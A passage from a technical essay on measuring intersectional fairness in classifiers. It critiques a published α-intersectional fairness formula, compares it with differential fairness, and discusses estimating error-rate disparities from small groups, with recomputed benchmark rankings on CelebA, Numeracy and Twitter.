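They also prove that IF for any smaller set of attributes is at most IF for the full intersections, as with differential fairness. Suppose again that groups 1 and 2 are men and groups 3 and 4 are women, with FPRs under A of 8.75 and 15.5 per cent. With the printed form, IF calculated from the extreme pair rises from 0.30 for the four groups to 0.36 for the two genders, which contradicts the theorem. With the corrected form, it falls from 0.40 to 0.30.

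Maheshwari's later doctoral thesis, *Measuring and Mitigating Allocation Unfairness Across the Machine Learning Pipeline* (2024), repeats the definition with the printed ratio and the 0.81 crossover, and a 2024 paper on synthetic data by Maheshwari and colleagues uses the same ratio. The IF values in their experiments also fit the printed ratio, which affects how those experiments rank debiasing methods. Anyone reusing the measure should check which form their code computes, for example by testing whether the relative part is 0 or 1 for two groups with equal errors.

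### The corrected form and differential fairness

Even with the direction fixed, setting α = 0 does not rank models in the same order as differential fairness. One example is the comparison between F and a model H whose worst-off and best-off groups have TPRs of 80 and 95 per cent.

| | Worst-off group | Best-off group | ε | IF corrected, α = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 50% | 60% | 0.182 | 0.20 |
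| H | 80% | 95% | 0.172 | 0.75 |

H is slightly fairer than F by ε but much less fair by the corrected IF, because ε compares success rates and IF compares errors. H finds 80 per cent of the positives in one group and 95 per cent in the other, a ratio of 1.19, while F finds 50 and 60 per cent, a ratio of 1.2. H therefore misses 20 and 5 per cent, a fourfold difference, while F misses 50 and 40 per cent, a ratio of only 1.25.

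The two versions of differential fairness for false positives differ in the same way. With specificity as m, the corrected relative part is 1 minus the lowest FPR divided by the highest. This equals 1 − e^(−ε), where ε is the value from Morina and colleagues' FPR version. At α = 0, the corrected IF therefore ranks classifiers the same way as that version, although Maheshwari and colleagues had rejected it in favour of specificity.

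Using 1 minus the ratio of performances as the relative part (the last row of the crossover table) does reproduce their differential fairness, but it puts the crossover between F and G at 0.50. None of the relative parts in that table gives both the stated crossover and the stated link to differential fairness.

The mismatch also undermines the reasons Maheshwari and colleagues give for using a ratio instead of a difference:

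- They argue that a ratio is independent of scale. Performances of 0.01 and 0.02 should count as just as unequal as 0.1 and 0.2, since in both cases the worse group does half as well. But the errors are 0.99 and 0.98 in one case and 0.9 and 0.8 in the other, so the corrected relative part is 0.01 and 0.11, almost the same as the differences they wanted to avoid.
- They argue that a ratio fits the 80 per cent rule. The rule compares favourable rates, and if a positive label is a job offer, H passes it with a ratio of 0.84, although its relative part is 0.75.
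- They argue that with a difference, the model with the better worst-off group would always win at α = 0.5. Their own example contradicts this. G has the better worst-off group, but with a difference F gets 0.30 and G gets 0.325.

Comparing errors also breaks a property that they claim for every α, that IF cannot get worse if the worst-off group improves by at least as many points as the best-off group. If both of F's TPRs rise by 30 points, to 80 and 90 per cent, ε falls from 0.18 to 0.12, as it should. But at α = 0.25 the corrected IF rises from 0.275 to 0.425, because the same ten-point gap is now half of the worst group's error instead of a fifth.

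### Whether the corrected form prevents levelling down

The example of F and G was meant to show a flaw in differential fairness. Under the corrected IF, F still counts as fairer than G for every α below 0.81, which includes all three recommended settings. At α = 0.75, F scores 0.425 and G scores 0.477. An auditor using any of the recommended settings would therefore still pick F, which is worse for both groups.

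The example classifiers give the same result.

| Corrected IF | A | B | C | Order, best first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.63 | B, A, C |
| α = 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.48 | B, A, C |
| α = 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.33 | B, A, C |
| α = 1 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.18 | C, A, B |

B has the highest FPR in every group, yet it ranks first at every recommended setting. It falls behind C only when α exceeds 0.94, and behind A only when α exceeds 0.95. The absolute and relative parts of the measure are on different scales, as the worst groups' FPRs differ by at most four percentage points, whereas the relative parts range from 0.18 to 0.78. When errors are fairly small, a weight of 0.75 on the absolute part therefore gives it much less than three-quarters of the influence.

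When α is below 1, harming only the best-off group improves the corrected IF, because it narrows the gap and leaves the worst group's error unchanged. Slides by Maheshwari and colleagues provide a test case. They start from eight groups with FPRs from 20 to 40 per cent, consider four changes to the extremes, and calculate the ratio of the highest FPR to the lowest. The last two columns of the table add the corrected IF.

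| Change | Lowest FPR | Highest FPR | FPR ratio | IF, α = 0.5 | IF, α = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 40% | 2.0 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| Worst group improves | 20% | 30% | 1.5 | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| Worst improves, best gets worse | 25% | 30% | 1.2 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| Both improve | 10% | 15% | 1.5 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Both get worse | 30% | 50% | 1.7 | 0.45 | 0.48 |

The FPR ratio falls even when both groups get worse, which was the point of the slides. The specificity ratio, which the paper uses, rises in that case, from 1.33 to 1.40. The corrected IF improves on a pure ratio, especially at α = 0.75, where improving both groups gets the best value and harming both gets the worst. But at both α = 0.5 and α = 0.75, improving the worst group and harming the best one scores better than improving the worst group alone, though the only difference is that more honest people in the best-off group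 get flagged. At α = 0.5, this combination also scores slightly better than cutting both rates to 15 per cent or less.

α-intersectional fairness also has problems when error rates are very low. The earlier classifier that makes no false positives in three groups and flags 1 per cent of honest people in the fourth has a relative part of 1. Its IF at α = 0.5 is 0.505, which is worse than classifier A's 0.40. This value is finite, unlike the FPR version of ε, but the developer could cut it to 0.005 by wrongly flagging 1 per cent of honest people in each of the other three groups.

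### Minimum rates instead of equality

Mittelstadt and colleagues propose replacing comparisons between groups with minimum rate constraints, which require every group to reach a set level of some rate, such as a TPR of at least 80 per cent. Making a better-off group worse off does not in itself help to meet the constraint, so a developer has no reason to do it unless it allows another group to gain. For false positives, the constraint is a ceiling. If the ceiling is 20 per cent, A and C pass and B fails, and if it is 18 per cent, only C passes.

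Raising the minimum rate of positive predictions step by step on the Adult data increased the rate for women until it reached the men's, after which the two rose together. The rates became equal without any fall in the men's rate. For a given degree of equality, however, this method usually loses more accuracy than the two-sided one. A ceiling on the FPR also needs to be paired with another requirement, because a classifier that flags nobody meets any ceiling but catches no fraud.

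Someone still has to decide what level of error is acceptable. Mittelstadt and colleagues consider this an advantage of the method, because it forces the people responsible to discuss how much harm they will accept and what resources would reduce it.

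## Estimating the measures from small groups

The measures so far treat each group's error rate as a known number. In practice an auditor estimates the rates from a sample, and in a small group one or two cases can change the estimate a lot. These errors usually raise the estimate of ε in differential fairness, so a classifier that treats every group alike will tend to look unfair.

### Why chance raises ε

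An estimate of a group's false-positive rate (FPR) uses only the group's actual negatives. If half of a group of 40 defendants reoffend, the estimate is based on the other 20. A ratio between two such rates is even less reliable, because its precision depends on the number of false positives. For a group with n negatives and a true FPR of p, the standard error of the logarithm of the estimated rate is roughly √((1 − p)/(np)), where np is the expected number of false positives. With 20 negatives and an FPR of 10 per cent, np is 2 and the standard error is 0.67, so estimates that are wrong by a factor of two are common.

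ε then compares the highest estimate with the lowest, and with many groups these lie far apart by chance alone. Take eight groups with 20 negatives each and a true FPR of 10 per cent in every group, so the true ε is 0. The probability that a given group shows no false positives is 0.9²⁰, or 12 per cent. The probability that at least one of the eight shows none is 1 − (1 − 0.12)⁸, or 65 per cent, and the raw estimate of ε is then infinite unless no group has any. There is also a 68 per cent chance that at least one group shows four or more false positives, an apparent FPR of 20 per cent or higher.

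The estimate of ε improves only slowly as the groups grow. With 500 negatives in each of the eight groups, the standard error of each log-rate is 0.134. The gap between the highest and lowest of eight normally distributed values averages 2.85 standard errors, so the expected estimate of ε is about 0.38, even though all the groups face the same risk. This is well above 0.2231, the value that corresponds to the 80 per cent rule. Each group would need about 1,500 negatives to bring the expected estimate below 0.2231.

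Suppose the FPRs of the three example classifiers are estimates. The table gives approximate 95 per cent intervals for the FPR version of ε, first using the original 10,000 negatives and then using a sample a tenth as large with the same rates.

| | ε | Interval, 10,000 negatives | Interval, 1,000 negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.92 | 0.72–1.12 | 0.29–1.55 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.03–0.38 | 0–0.76 |
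| C | 1.50 | 1.27–1.74 | 0.77–2.24 |

With 10,000 negatives, the three intervals do not overlap. With 1,000, group 4 has only 50 negatives, and the interval for A overlaps both of the others. These intervals are somewhat too narrow, because they are calculated as if the auditor had decided to compare groups 1 and 4 before seeing the data.

### How the pseudo-count sets the answer

Auditors usually handle a zero count by smoothing, which adds a pseudo-count α to both the group's false positives and its true negatives. The estimated FPR is then (false positives + α)/(negatives + 2α). The table shows the results of three pseudo-counts for a group with 20 negatives and no false positives. It compares this group with a large group whose FPR is 10 per cent, and then with another group with 20 negatives and four false positives.

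| α | Smoothed FPR | ε against a group at 10% | ε against 4 of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5% | 0.79 | 1.61 |
| 0.5 | 2.4% | 1.44 | 2.20 |
| 0.01 | 0.05% | 5.30 | 5.99 |

The data are the same in every row, and the true ε may well be 0. An auditor who sets α to 0.01 because they think a tiny pseudo-count interferes least with the data gets the most extreme estimate. An estimate of ε from small groups therefore means little unless the auditor also reports α.

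The specificity version is much less sensitive to α. For the groups with no and four false positives out of 20, it is 0.21 with α = 1 and 0.22 with α = 0.01, because specificities near 1 change little with α. The gap it measures may still not exist.

### Smoothing, the bootstrap and the Bayesian estimator

Morina and colleagues compared three ways of estimating ε.

1. Smoothed estimation calculates one smoothed rate per group and takes the log-ratio of the highest to the lowest. It is fast, but it gives no indication of how reliable the result is.
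2. Bootstrap estimation draws a new dataset of the same size from the original, with replacement, and repeats the smoothed calculation on it. After 1,000 repetitions, the average is the estimate and the spread gives a confidence interval.
3. Bayesian estimation starts from a Beta distribution for each group's rate, with parameters α and β that act as pseudo-counts. After k positive labels among n people, the updated distribution is Beta(α + k, β + n − k). The auditor draws one rate per group from these distributions, calculates ε, and repeats this 1,000 times. The draws again give an average and an interval.

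The smoothed and Bayesian estimators provably converge to the true ε as the data grow, whatever the pseudo-counts, but this gives an auditor with 20 cases little assurance that the estimate is accurate.

They tested the estimators on an invented population with six groups. One group had 5 per cent of the people and a positive rate of 5 per cent, another had 55 per cent of the people and a positive rate of 95 per cent, and the other four each had 10 per cent of the people and a positive rate of 50 per cent. The true ε for positive labels is ln(0.95/0.05), or 2.94. They generated 1,000 datasets at each of several sizes and measured the mean squared error. The Bayesian estimator had the lowest error at every size. At small sizes, the bootstrap did slightly worse than plain smoothing, because some resampled datasets contained few or no people from the smallest group.

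The result does not show that Bayesian averaging caused the improvement, because the estimators used different pseudo-counts: 0.01 for smoothing and the bootstrap, and 1/3 for the Bayesian prior. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 people, and the smallest group has 50 members and, by chance, no positives, which happens about 8 per cent of the time. Smoothing with 0.01 gives an ε of about 8.5, the Bayesian average gives about 7.0, and smoothing with 1/3 gives about 5.0, the closest of the three to 2.94. In this case the larger pseudo-count accounts for the improvement, and averaging the draws of ε makes the estimate worse, because a few draws with rates very close to zero produce very large ratios.

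The Bayesian method's intervals better reflect how little the auditor knows about a small group's rate. If a group of 20 negatives has no false positives, every bootstrap copy also has none, so the bootstrap treats the group's FPR as certain. With a flat prior (α = β = 1), the Bayesian interval for that FPR runs from 0.1 to 16 per cent. An interval for ε itself is harder to interpret. The rates in any one draw are never exactly equal, so an interval that leaves out the smallest draws excludes 0 even when all the groups have the same true rate.

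### Soft counts and hard counts

Another way to avoid zeros is to measure ε with the soft counts used in training, which sum predicted probabilities instead of counting decisions. Foulds and colleagues proposed this because ε can be unstable when a classifier gives nearly everyone the same label. The soft version of a group's FPR is the average score among members whose true label is negative.

Soft and hard counts can give very different results. Suppose everyone in one group has a score of 0.4, everyone in another has 0.6, and the classifier gives the positive label to scores of 0.5 or more. Soft counts give positive rates of 40 and 60 per cent, a log-ratio of 0.41, while hard counts give 0 and 100 per cent, which makes ε infinite.

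The choice changed a ranking in Foulds and colleagues' experiments. On the Adult income data, they trained networks with their penalty on ε for parity of outcomes, using three targets: the ε of the original data, 0.2231 and 0.

| Training target | Accuracy | ε, soft counts | ε, hard counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 83.9% | 1.646 | 2.115 |
| ε of the data | 83.9% | 1.629 | 2.034 |
| ε = 0.2231 | 82.3% | 0.379 | 1.676 |
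| ε = 0 | 81.1% | 0.428 | 1.602 |

The network trained for the 80 per cent rule is the fairest by soft counts, but the network trained for perfect equality (ε = 0) is the fairest by hard counts. The differences between the two networks are small, and Foulds and colleagues give single values without intervals, so either order may be due to chance. On the COMPAS data, the network trained for ε = 0 is the fairest by both counts.

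The gap between the two columns matters more than the reversal. For the network trained for the 80 per cent rule, the most extreme groups differ by a factor of up to 1.5 in soft counts and up to 5.3 in hard counts. The training penalty used soft counts, which can be nearly equal across groups while the decisions remain very unequal. Hard counts describe what happens to people if an office acts on the label. Soft counts would describe it only if the office made each decision by lottery, with the score as the probability.

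### Correcting the upward bias

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, examined six common summaries of the differences between groups, including the ratio of the highest rate to the lowest. They divided 5,000 simulated people evenly into between 5 and 150 groups and drew each group's results at random from a known true rate. Over 1,000 runs, all six summaries were too high on average, and the excess grew with the number of groups. An audit can therefore rank attributes wrongly. If a classifier is equally unfair across 40 language groups and 15 age groups, the differences between language groups will tend to look larger because each group is smaller.

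For the variance between groups, the excess has a simple formula:

expected observed variance = true variance + average sampling variance of the group rates

Suppose 100 groups of 50 people each have a true accuracy of 80 per cent. The sampling variance of each group's rate is 0.8 × 0.2/50 = 0.0032. An auditor would therefore expect the observed rates to have a standard deviation of about 5.7 percentage points, even though the groups' true rates are the same. The correction for this sampling noise subtracts the average sampling variance from the observed variance and replaces a negative result with zero. The statistician William Cochran introduced it in 1954 for a different purpose.

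A bootstrap interval needs a further correction. The observed rates already contain sampling noise, and drawing new datasets from them adds more, so the sampling variance of a resampled rate is nearly twice that of an observed rate. Lum and colleagues' double-corrected estimator therefore subtracts about twice the sampling variance from each bootstrap result. They tested it with 100 groups of either 50 people each or between 10 and 90. The true rates were either all 80 per cent or evenly spaced from 10 to 90 per cent. The table shows how often a 95 per cent bootstrap interval contained the true variance.

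| True rates | Group sizes | Uncorrected | Corrected once | Double-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Equal | 0% | 0% | 99.7% |
| Equal | Unequal | 0% | 0% | 99.3% |
| Unequal | Equal | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |
| Unequal | Unequal | 10.4% | 60.4% | 93.0% |

When the groups were truly equal, neither the uncorrected nor the once-corrected interval ever contained the true value, so a standard bootstrap would have indicated a disparity every time.

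They then audited a classifier on the Adult data, using five racial groups, eight age groups and the 40 intersections. The oldest age group made up 0.1 per cent of the test data, or about 15 people. The uncorrected intervals indicated clear differences in true-positive rates by race and by age, but the double-corrected intervals included zero.

Among the example classifiers, the correction matters most for B. The observed variance of its four FPRs is 3.6 squared percentage points, of which sampling noise would account for 1.3. For A, noise accounts for 1.1 of 28. With a tenth of the data, the expected noise variance for B would be 13, so the corrected variance would be zero.

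The method corrects the variance but not ε, because the bias of a highest-to-lowest ratio has no comparably simple formula. An auditor can use it to check whether the groups differ at all, but not to identify the worst-off group or estimate how badly that group fares.

### Borrowing information from other groups

On the Adult data, the smallest group defined by gender and nationality has 963 people, and adding race reduces the smallest group to 5, too few for any method that treats each group separately. Foulds, Islam and colleagues (2018), in *Bayesian Modeling of Intersectional Fairness*, estimated such groups partly from data on other groups that share some of their attributes. Their hierarchical model works as follows:

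1. A logistic regression predicts the outcome from the separate attributes, such as gender and race, which gives a predicted rate for every combination.
2. Each group's own rate varies around this prediction. The model learns from the data how far groups typically depart from it.
3. A group with many cases can end up far from the prediction, while a group with few stays close to it.
4. The analyst averages each group's probability over the model's uncertainty and calculates a single ε from the averages.

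The order of operations in step 4 matters. Foulds and colleagues found that calculating ε for each draw and then taking the median sometimes gave an estimate far from the true value, for the same reason that the Bayesian average overshoots in the example with 50 people.

The test of the method compared ε estimated from 1 per cent of the data with its value from the full data. The table shows the average error over ten samples.

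| Method | Adult | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|
| Raw counts | 2.105 | 0.541 |
| Smoothed counts | 0.740 | 0.485 |
| Bayesian logistic regression | 0.572 | 0.208 |
| Hierarchical model | 0.341 | 0.393 |
| Average of all models | 1.489 | 0.835 |

The hierarchical model cut the error on Adult by more than four-fifths. More sophisticated models did not always help, since a Bayesian neural network had an error of 2.210 on Adult, worse than raw counts. The full-data value was itself estimated as the median over all the competing models, so the errors measure distance from a consensus rather than from a known true value.

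The models that did well assume that the separate attributes are a good guide to their combinations. In the 10/30/30/10 table from the first section, every marginal rate is 20 per cent, so neither gender nor race alone helps predict a group's FPR. With little data, a hierarchical model would pull all four groups towards 20 per cent and hide most of the disparity that an intersectional audit is meant to find. With enough data, the group effects in step 2 would recover it.

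Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024), in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, include an indicator for every full group as well as for each attribute value, so their regression can capture this pattern. A penalty, with its strength set by cross-validation, pushes the coefficients towards zero. With no penalty, the method returns the raw group rates, and with a very strong one it returns the same average for every group. Large groups count for more in the fit because their rates are more precise.

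They tested the regression on a model that predicts whether diabetes patients will return to hospital within 30 days. They treated the records of 73,988 admissions as the truth and drew 20 evaluation samples of 5,000 from them. Race, age and gender gave 32 groups. In one sample, eight groups had fewer than ten patients, and only six patients were Hispanic women over 80. For six performance measures, including the FPR, the regression was considerably more accurate than raw rates, especially for groups of 25 or fewer. Two older methods that pull every group's estimate towards the average, James–Stein and empirical Bayes, did almost as well. The regression's confidence intervals were up to 20 per cent narrower than the standard ones and still contained the truth about as often as they should.

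The regression also allows one overall test in place of 32 separate ones. Herlihy and colleagues first fitted a model with clinical features, such as the number of earlier hospital visits, and then checked whether adding race, age and gender improved the fit. It did for the FPR (p < 0.001), so the clinical features alone did not account for the differences. They found no significant variation between groups in the false-negative rate, but they attribute this to the small sample and do not conclude that the groups were equal.

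Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, brought in a technique from survey statistics called the Fay–Herriot model, which government statisticians developed for districts with few respondents. The model weights a group's own estimate by

σ²/(σ² + d)

where σ² is the true variance between groups and d is the sampling variance of the group's estimate. The rest of the weight goes to a prediction based on all the groups.

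Suppose FPRs vary between groups with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points around an average of 10 per cent, and the prediction is that average. For a group with 20 negatives, d is 0.1 × 0.9/20 = 0.0045 and σ² is 0.0025, so the group's own estimate gets a weight of 0.36. If the group has no false positives, its estimated FPR is 6.4 per cent, and ε against a group at 10 per cent is 0.44, with no need for a pseudo-count. But if a group's true FPR is 30 per cent and the classifier flags 6 of the 20 negatives in the sample, the estimate is only 17 per cent. The method therefore understates real harm to a small group as well as preventing false alarms.

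*Small Area Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing* (2026), a study of educational test scores, found in simulations that, for extremely small groups, heavy pooling made the intervals more reliable but increased the error of the estimates when the groups that supplied the information differed from the target group.

Kawano and colleagues reduce d before smoothing, so less borrowing is needed. An automatic grader scores every case, and people label a random sample. The researchers use the difference between labels and scores in the sample to correct the grader's average error, then smooth the corrected estimates. They applied this method to 34 types of benchmark task and to people's grades for conversations with a deployed AI agent, with task or conversation types in place of demographic groups. In both cases, the smoothed estimates were more accurate than estimates from each category alone, and the intervals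 contained the true value at close to the stated rate. They also developed a form of cross-validation to decide whether to smooth and which model to use, a choice that earlier work on AI evaluation had left open.

### How many cases a guarantee requires

Generalization bounds state how far a rate measured on a sample can be from the rate in the population. For each group, Foulds and colleagues proved that with probability 1 − δ the error is at most of the order of

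√((V log m + log(1/δ))/m)

where m is the number of people sampled from that group and V, the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, measures how flexible the class of classifiers is. The bound holds for every classifier in the class at once, so it also covers one that a developer selected using the same data. For an FPR, m counts only the group's negatives.

The formula leaves out constants and some logarithmic factors, so it does not give a sample size. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, gives one for a single finished classifier tested on fresh data. With 95 per cent confidence, a rate estimated from 20 cases is within about 30 percentage points of the truth, and a rate estimated from 500 cases is within about 6. Getting within one point takes about 18,400 cases. These are worst-case figures. If the FPR is near 10 per cent, the ordinary margin of error for 500 cases is about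 2.6 points.

### Testing many groups

An auditor can test whether chance could explain a group's gap instead of guaranteeing a precise estimate. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, compare each group's rate of favourable decisions with that of everyone else. If the group and the rest each have at least 30 favourable and 30 unfavourable decisions, they use a Wald test, which assumes that the estimated gap is approximately normally distributed. Otherwise they draw rates from a Bayesian model with a flat prior, as in the Beta method above, and check whether the middle 95 per cent of the simulated gaps includes zero. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) describes the same procedure. The method extends to error rates if the auditor keeps only people whose true label is negative, for false positive rates, or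 positive, for false negative rates.

They also calculated the smallest group in which the test can detect a gap. If the classifier rejects half of all people, it must reject at least nine members of a group of ten for the gap to be significant. If it rejects 90 per cent, even a group whose members are all rejected must have at least 35 members.

The second calculation also applies to a fraud check with an overall FPR of 10 per cent, which clears 90 per cent of honest claimants. A group with no false positives needs at least 35 negatives before the test can show that its FPR is lower than average, so the group of 20 that produced an ε of 5.3 is too small. A group of 20 needs at least five false positives, an apparent FPR of 25 per cent, before the test can show that its FPR is higher than average.

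Ferrara and colleagues compared their test with a conventional audit that reports any gap above 10 percentage points. They randomly split the COMPAS and Adult data into training and test sets 20 times and trained a new classifier each time. For one small COMPAS group, the conventional audit reported a violation in about half of the splits, while their test gave the same result in all 20. For one large Adult group, the gap stayed below 10 points but was statistically significant. They also plotted each group's contribution to γ, the subgroup-fairness measure, and found no cut-off that separated the significant gaps from the others.

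Their algorithm tests each group at the 5 per cent level and doesn't adjust for the number of groups. If 60 groups are equal and the tests are independent, about three will look significant, and the chance of at least one false alarm is 95 per cent. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5 per cent by 60, which keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5 per cent but makes small groups even harder to test. In the fraud example, a group with no false positives would then need 73 negatives instead of 35.

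### Biased samples

All these methods assume that the labelled cases are a random sample, or that the auditor knows each case's chance of selection. Kawano and colleagues tested what happens when neither holds, using conversations in which people had rated every response from a language model. They drew samples that included rejected responses at about twice the rate of others, then analysed them as if they were random. Averaged over 63 categories, the error did not shrink as the sample grew, and the 95 per cent intervals contained the true value much less than 95 per cent of the time.

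If a benefits office learns whether a claim was honest only by investigating it, and it mostly investigates flagged claims, then most of the claims it knows to be honest are ones the classifier flagged. The FPR calculated from them is far too high. If investigators also look into unflagged claims from some groups more often than others, the estimated FPRs differ even when the true ones are equal. The office can correct both errors by investigating a random sample of unflagged claims in every group and weighting each claim by the inverse of its chance of selection.

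## How rankings change in the false-positive-rate benchmarks

Maheshwari and colleagues used their measure, α-intersectional fairness (IF), to compare five ways of training a classifier. An early draft, *How to Capture Intersectional Fairness* (2023), covered four methods on three datasets, and the published version added a fifth method and a fourth dataset. The lowest and highest group false-positive rates (FPRs) they published are enough to recompute the other measures and see which method ranks first on each.

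### The datasets and the methods

The classifiers had four tasks, and the researchers reduced every protected attribute to two values.

- CelebA contains 202,599 photographs of faces. The classifier predicts whether the person is smiling, and the protected attributes are sex, youth, attractiveness and pale skin, as labelled in the dataset.
- The Twitter data are English tweets that the classifier sorts into hate speech and other speech. The attributes are the author's age, race, gender and country.
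- Numeracy and Anxiety both come from a collection of 8,502 written responses with psychological scores. The classifier predicts from the text whether a person scores high or low, and the attributes are gender, race, age and income.

A false positive does the most harm in the Twitter data, where it labels a harmless tweet as hate speech. On CelebA, it only labels an unsmiling face as smiling.

Four two-valued attributes make 16 full intersections. With coarser groups such as all women included, p attributes make 3ᵖ − 1 groups, or 80 for Twitter. The draft gives 63 because it uses the incorrect formula p³ − 1. According to *Leveling up in Intersectional Fairness*, a workshop abstract from the same project, the smallest Twitter group has 300 tweets and the largest more than 6,000. A test set with a fifth of the Numeracy responses holds about 1,700 people, an average of 106 per intersection.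 If half of them are negatives, an FPR of 40 per cent in an average-sized group has a standard error of about 7 percentage points.

Every method used the same small neural network with three hidden layers. It worked on vectors from a pretrained text or image model, which the researchers left unchanged. They averaged the results over five runs and estimated group rates from 1,000 bootstrap samples. The five methods were:

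- **Unconstrained.** The network minimizes its prediction error and ignores the protected attributes. The other methods have to improve on this baseline.
- **Adversarial.** A second network tries to guess the protected attributes from the first network's internal representation, and the first network learns to prevent this while still doing its task. The benchmark follows the version that Li, Baldwin and Cohn (2018) proposed in *Towards Robust and Privacy-preserving Text Representations*.
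- **FairGrad.** Maheshwari and Perrot (2022), in *FairGrad*, give each group a weight in training, which rises while the group does worse than average and falls while it does better. A weight can become negative, in which case training pushes the network towards mistakes on that group.
- **INLP.** Iterative nullspace projection, from Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues' *Null It Out* (2020), trains a linear classifier to predict the protected attribute, removes the direction it relied on from the data, and repeats this until little linear information is left. For several attributes at once, the benchmark uses an extension from Subramanian, Han and colleagues' *Evaluating Debiasing Techniques for Intersectional Biases* (2021).
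- **Fair MixUp.** Chuang and Mroueh (2021), in *Fair Mixup*, create artificial examples that lie between members of different groups. They penalize the network if its predictions change along the path from one group to the other.

### CelebA

The first two columns of the table contain the published FPRs. The other columns are recomputed from these rounded rates, with each method's rank in brackets (1 is best). DF is differential fairness calculated from specificity, as in the paper. "IF as printed" uses the paper's formula at α = 0.5, in which a wider gap between groups improves the score. "IF corrected" reverses this, so a wider gap worsens the score.

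| | Lowest FPR | Highest FPR | Highest ÷ lowest | DF | IF as printed | IF corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 8% | 36% (3) | 4.50 (3) | 0.36 (4) | 0.29 (2) | 0.57 (4) |
| Adversarial | 7% | 32% (1) | 4.57 (4) | 0.31 (1) | 0.27 (1) | 0.55 (3) |
| FairGrad | 14% | 39% (5) | 2.79 (1) | 0.34 (3) | 0.37 (5) | 0.52 (1) |
| INLP | 9% | 34% (2) | 3.78 (2) | 0.32 (2) | 0.30 (4) | 0.54 (2) |
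| Fair MixUp | 8% | 37% (4) | 4.63 (5) | 0.38 (5) | 0.29 (3) | 0.58 (5) |

FairGrad ranks first on two measures, third on one and last on two. Its published IF is 0.40, the worst of the five. The recomputed value is slightly lower, at 0.37, because the table calculates it from the average rates, while the paper averages IF over bootstrap samples and runs.

FairGrad's lowest and highest group FPRs are 14 and 39 per cent, against 7 and 32 for the adversarial network. The gap is 25 points for both methods and for INLP. FairGrad is by far the fairest of the three by the ratio of the FPRs, but only because it wrongly labels more people in both extreme groups. Maheshwari and colleagues criticised the FPR version of differential fairness for this, and their own benchmark contains a clear example. The specificity version ranks the three methods by worst-group FPR, but the differences are tiny.

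The two forms of IF often rank methods in opposite orders because, at α = 0.5, their values add up to the worst group's FPR plus 0.5. When methods have the same worst-group FPR, one form's ranking is therefore the reverse of the other's.

Maheshwari and colleagues observe that Fair MixUp is the least unfair method on CelebA at α = 0 and one of the most unfair at α = 1. The α = 0 result is a sign of the reversal, because IF at α = 0 should rank methods as differential fairness does, and Fair MixUp has the worst differential fairness of the five methods. With the relative part corrected, Fair MixUp also has the worst IF at α = 0, though only narrowly.

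The reversal seems to have happened after the draft, where IF values mostly rise with the differential fairness values calculated from FPRs. On CelebA, FairGrad had the best IF (0.50) and the best differential fairness (1.40) in the draft, although its worst-group FPR tied with Fair MixUp's as the highest. In the published version, it had the worst IF. The researchers also retrained the models between versions, so the formula may not explain the whole change, but it is enough on its own to move FairGrad from first to last.

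Most of the differences in the table are small compared with the variation between runs. When the researchers repeated the CelebA experiment for a follow-up paper in 2024, the spread in worst-group FPR across runs was 1 point for the unconstrained network, 4 for FairGrad and 7 for Fair MixUp. Neighbouring methods in the 2023 table differ by only 1 or 2 points. Rounding also makes the ratios uncertain, because a published 8 per cent can be anything from 7.5 to 8.5. Rounding alone could reorder the last three methods in the ratio column, but FairGrad would stay first and INLP second.

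Maheshwari and colleagues conclude that every method except the adversarial one levelled down on CelebA. Their test counts harm to either the best-off or the worst-off group as levelling down. INLP fails it because the best-off group's FPR rose from 8 to 9 per cent, although the worst-off group's fell from 36 to 34. A one-point change is well within the variation between runs, so the evidence that INLP levelled down is weak. The evidence for FairGrad is stronger, since the best-off group's rate rose by six points and the worst-off group's by three.

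### Numeracy, Twitter and Anxiety

On the Numeracy data, INLP's rank changes in the same way as FairGrad's did on CelebA. In this table, DF and IF are the published values, and the ratio and corrected IF are recomputed.

| | Lowest FPR | Highest FPR | Highest ÷ lowest | DF | IF published | IF corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 22% | 50% (3) | 2.27 (3) | 0.44 (4) | 0.51 (3) | 0.53 (4) |
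| Adversarial | 14% | 38% (1) | 2.71 (5) | 0.33 (1) | 0.42 (1) | 0.51 (2) |
| FairGrad | 19% | 51% (4) | 2.68 (4) | 0.50 (5) | 0.45 (2) | 0.57 (5) |
| INLP | 27% | 52% (5) | 1.93 (1) | 0.42 (3) | 0.58 (5) | 0.50 (1) |
| Fair MixUp | 22% | 48% (2) | 2.18 (2) | 0.41 (2) | 0.52 (4) | 0.51 (3) |

INLP has the highest false-positive rates in both extreme groups, yet it ranks first on the ratio and on corrected IF. FairGrad ranks second on published IF but last on corrected IF. The corrected IF values of the best three methods are within about 0.01 of each other, so their order means little.

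Only the difference in worst-group FPR clearly exceeds the spreads. The adversarial network has a worst-group FPR of 38 per cent (spread 2 points), and the unconstrained network has 50 per cent (spread 4 points). Differential fairness hardly distinguishes the methods, with values from 0.33 to 0.50 and spreads between 0.10 and 0.22.

On Twitter, INLP ranks first on most measures, including worst-group FPR (38 per cent, against 46 to 51 for the others), the ratio, differential fairness and corrected IF. Published IF is nearly identical for all five methods, at 0.46 or 0.47. But INLP's balanced accuracy, the average of its true-positive rate (TPR) and specificity, is 67 per cent, against 81 for the unconstrained network. The spread of INLP's worst-group FPR is 18 points, so even its lead on that measure is uncertain.

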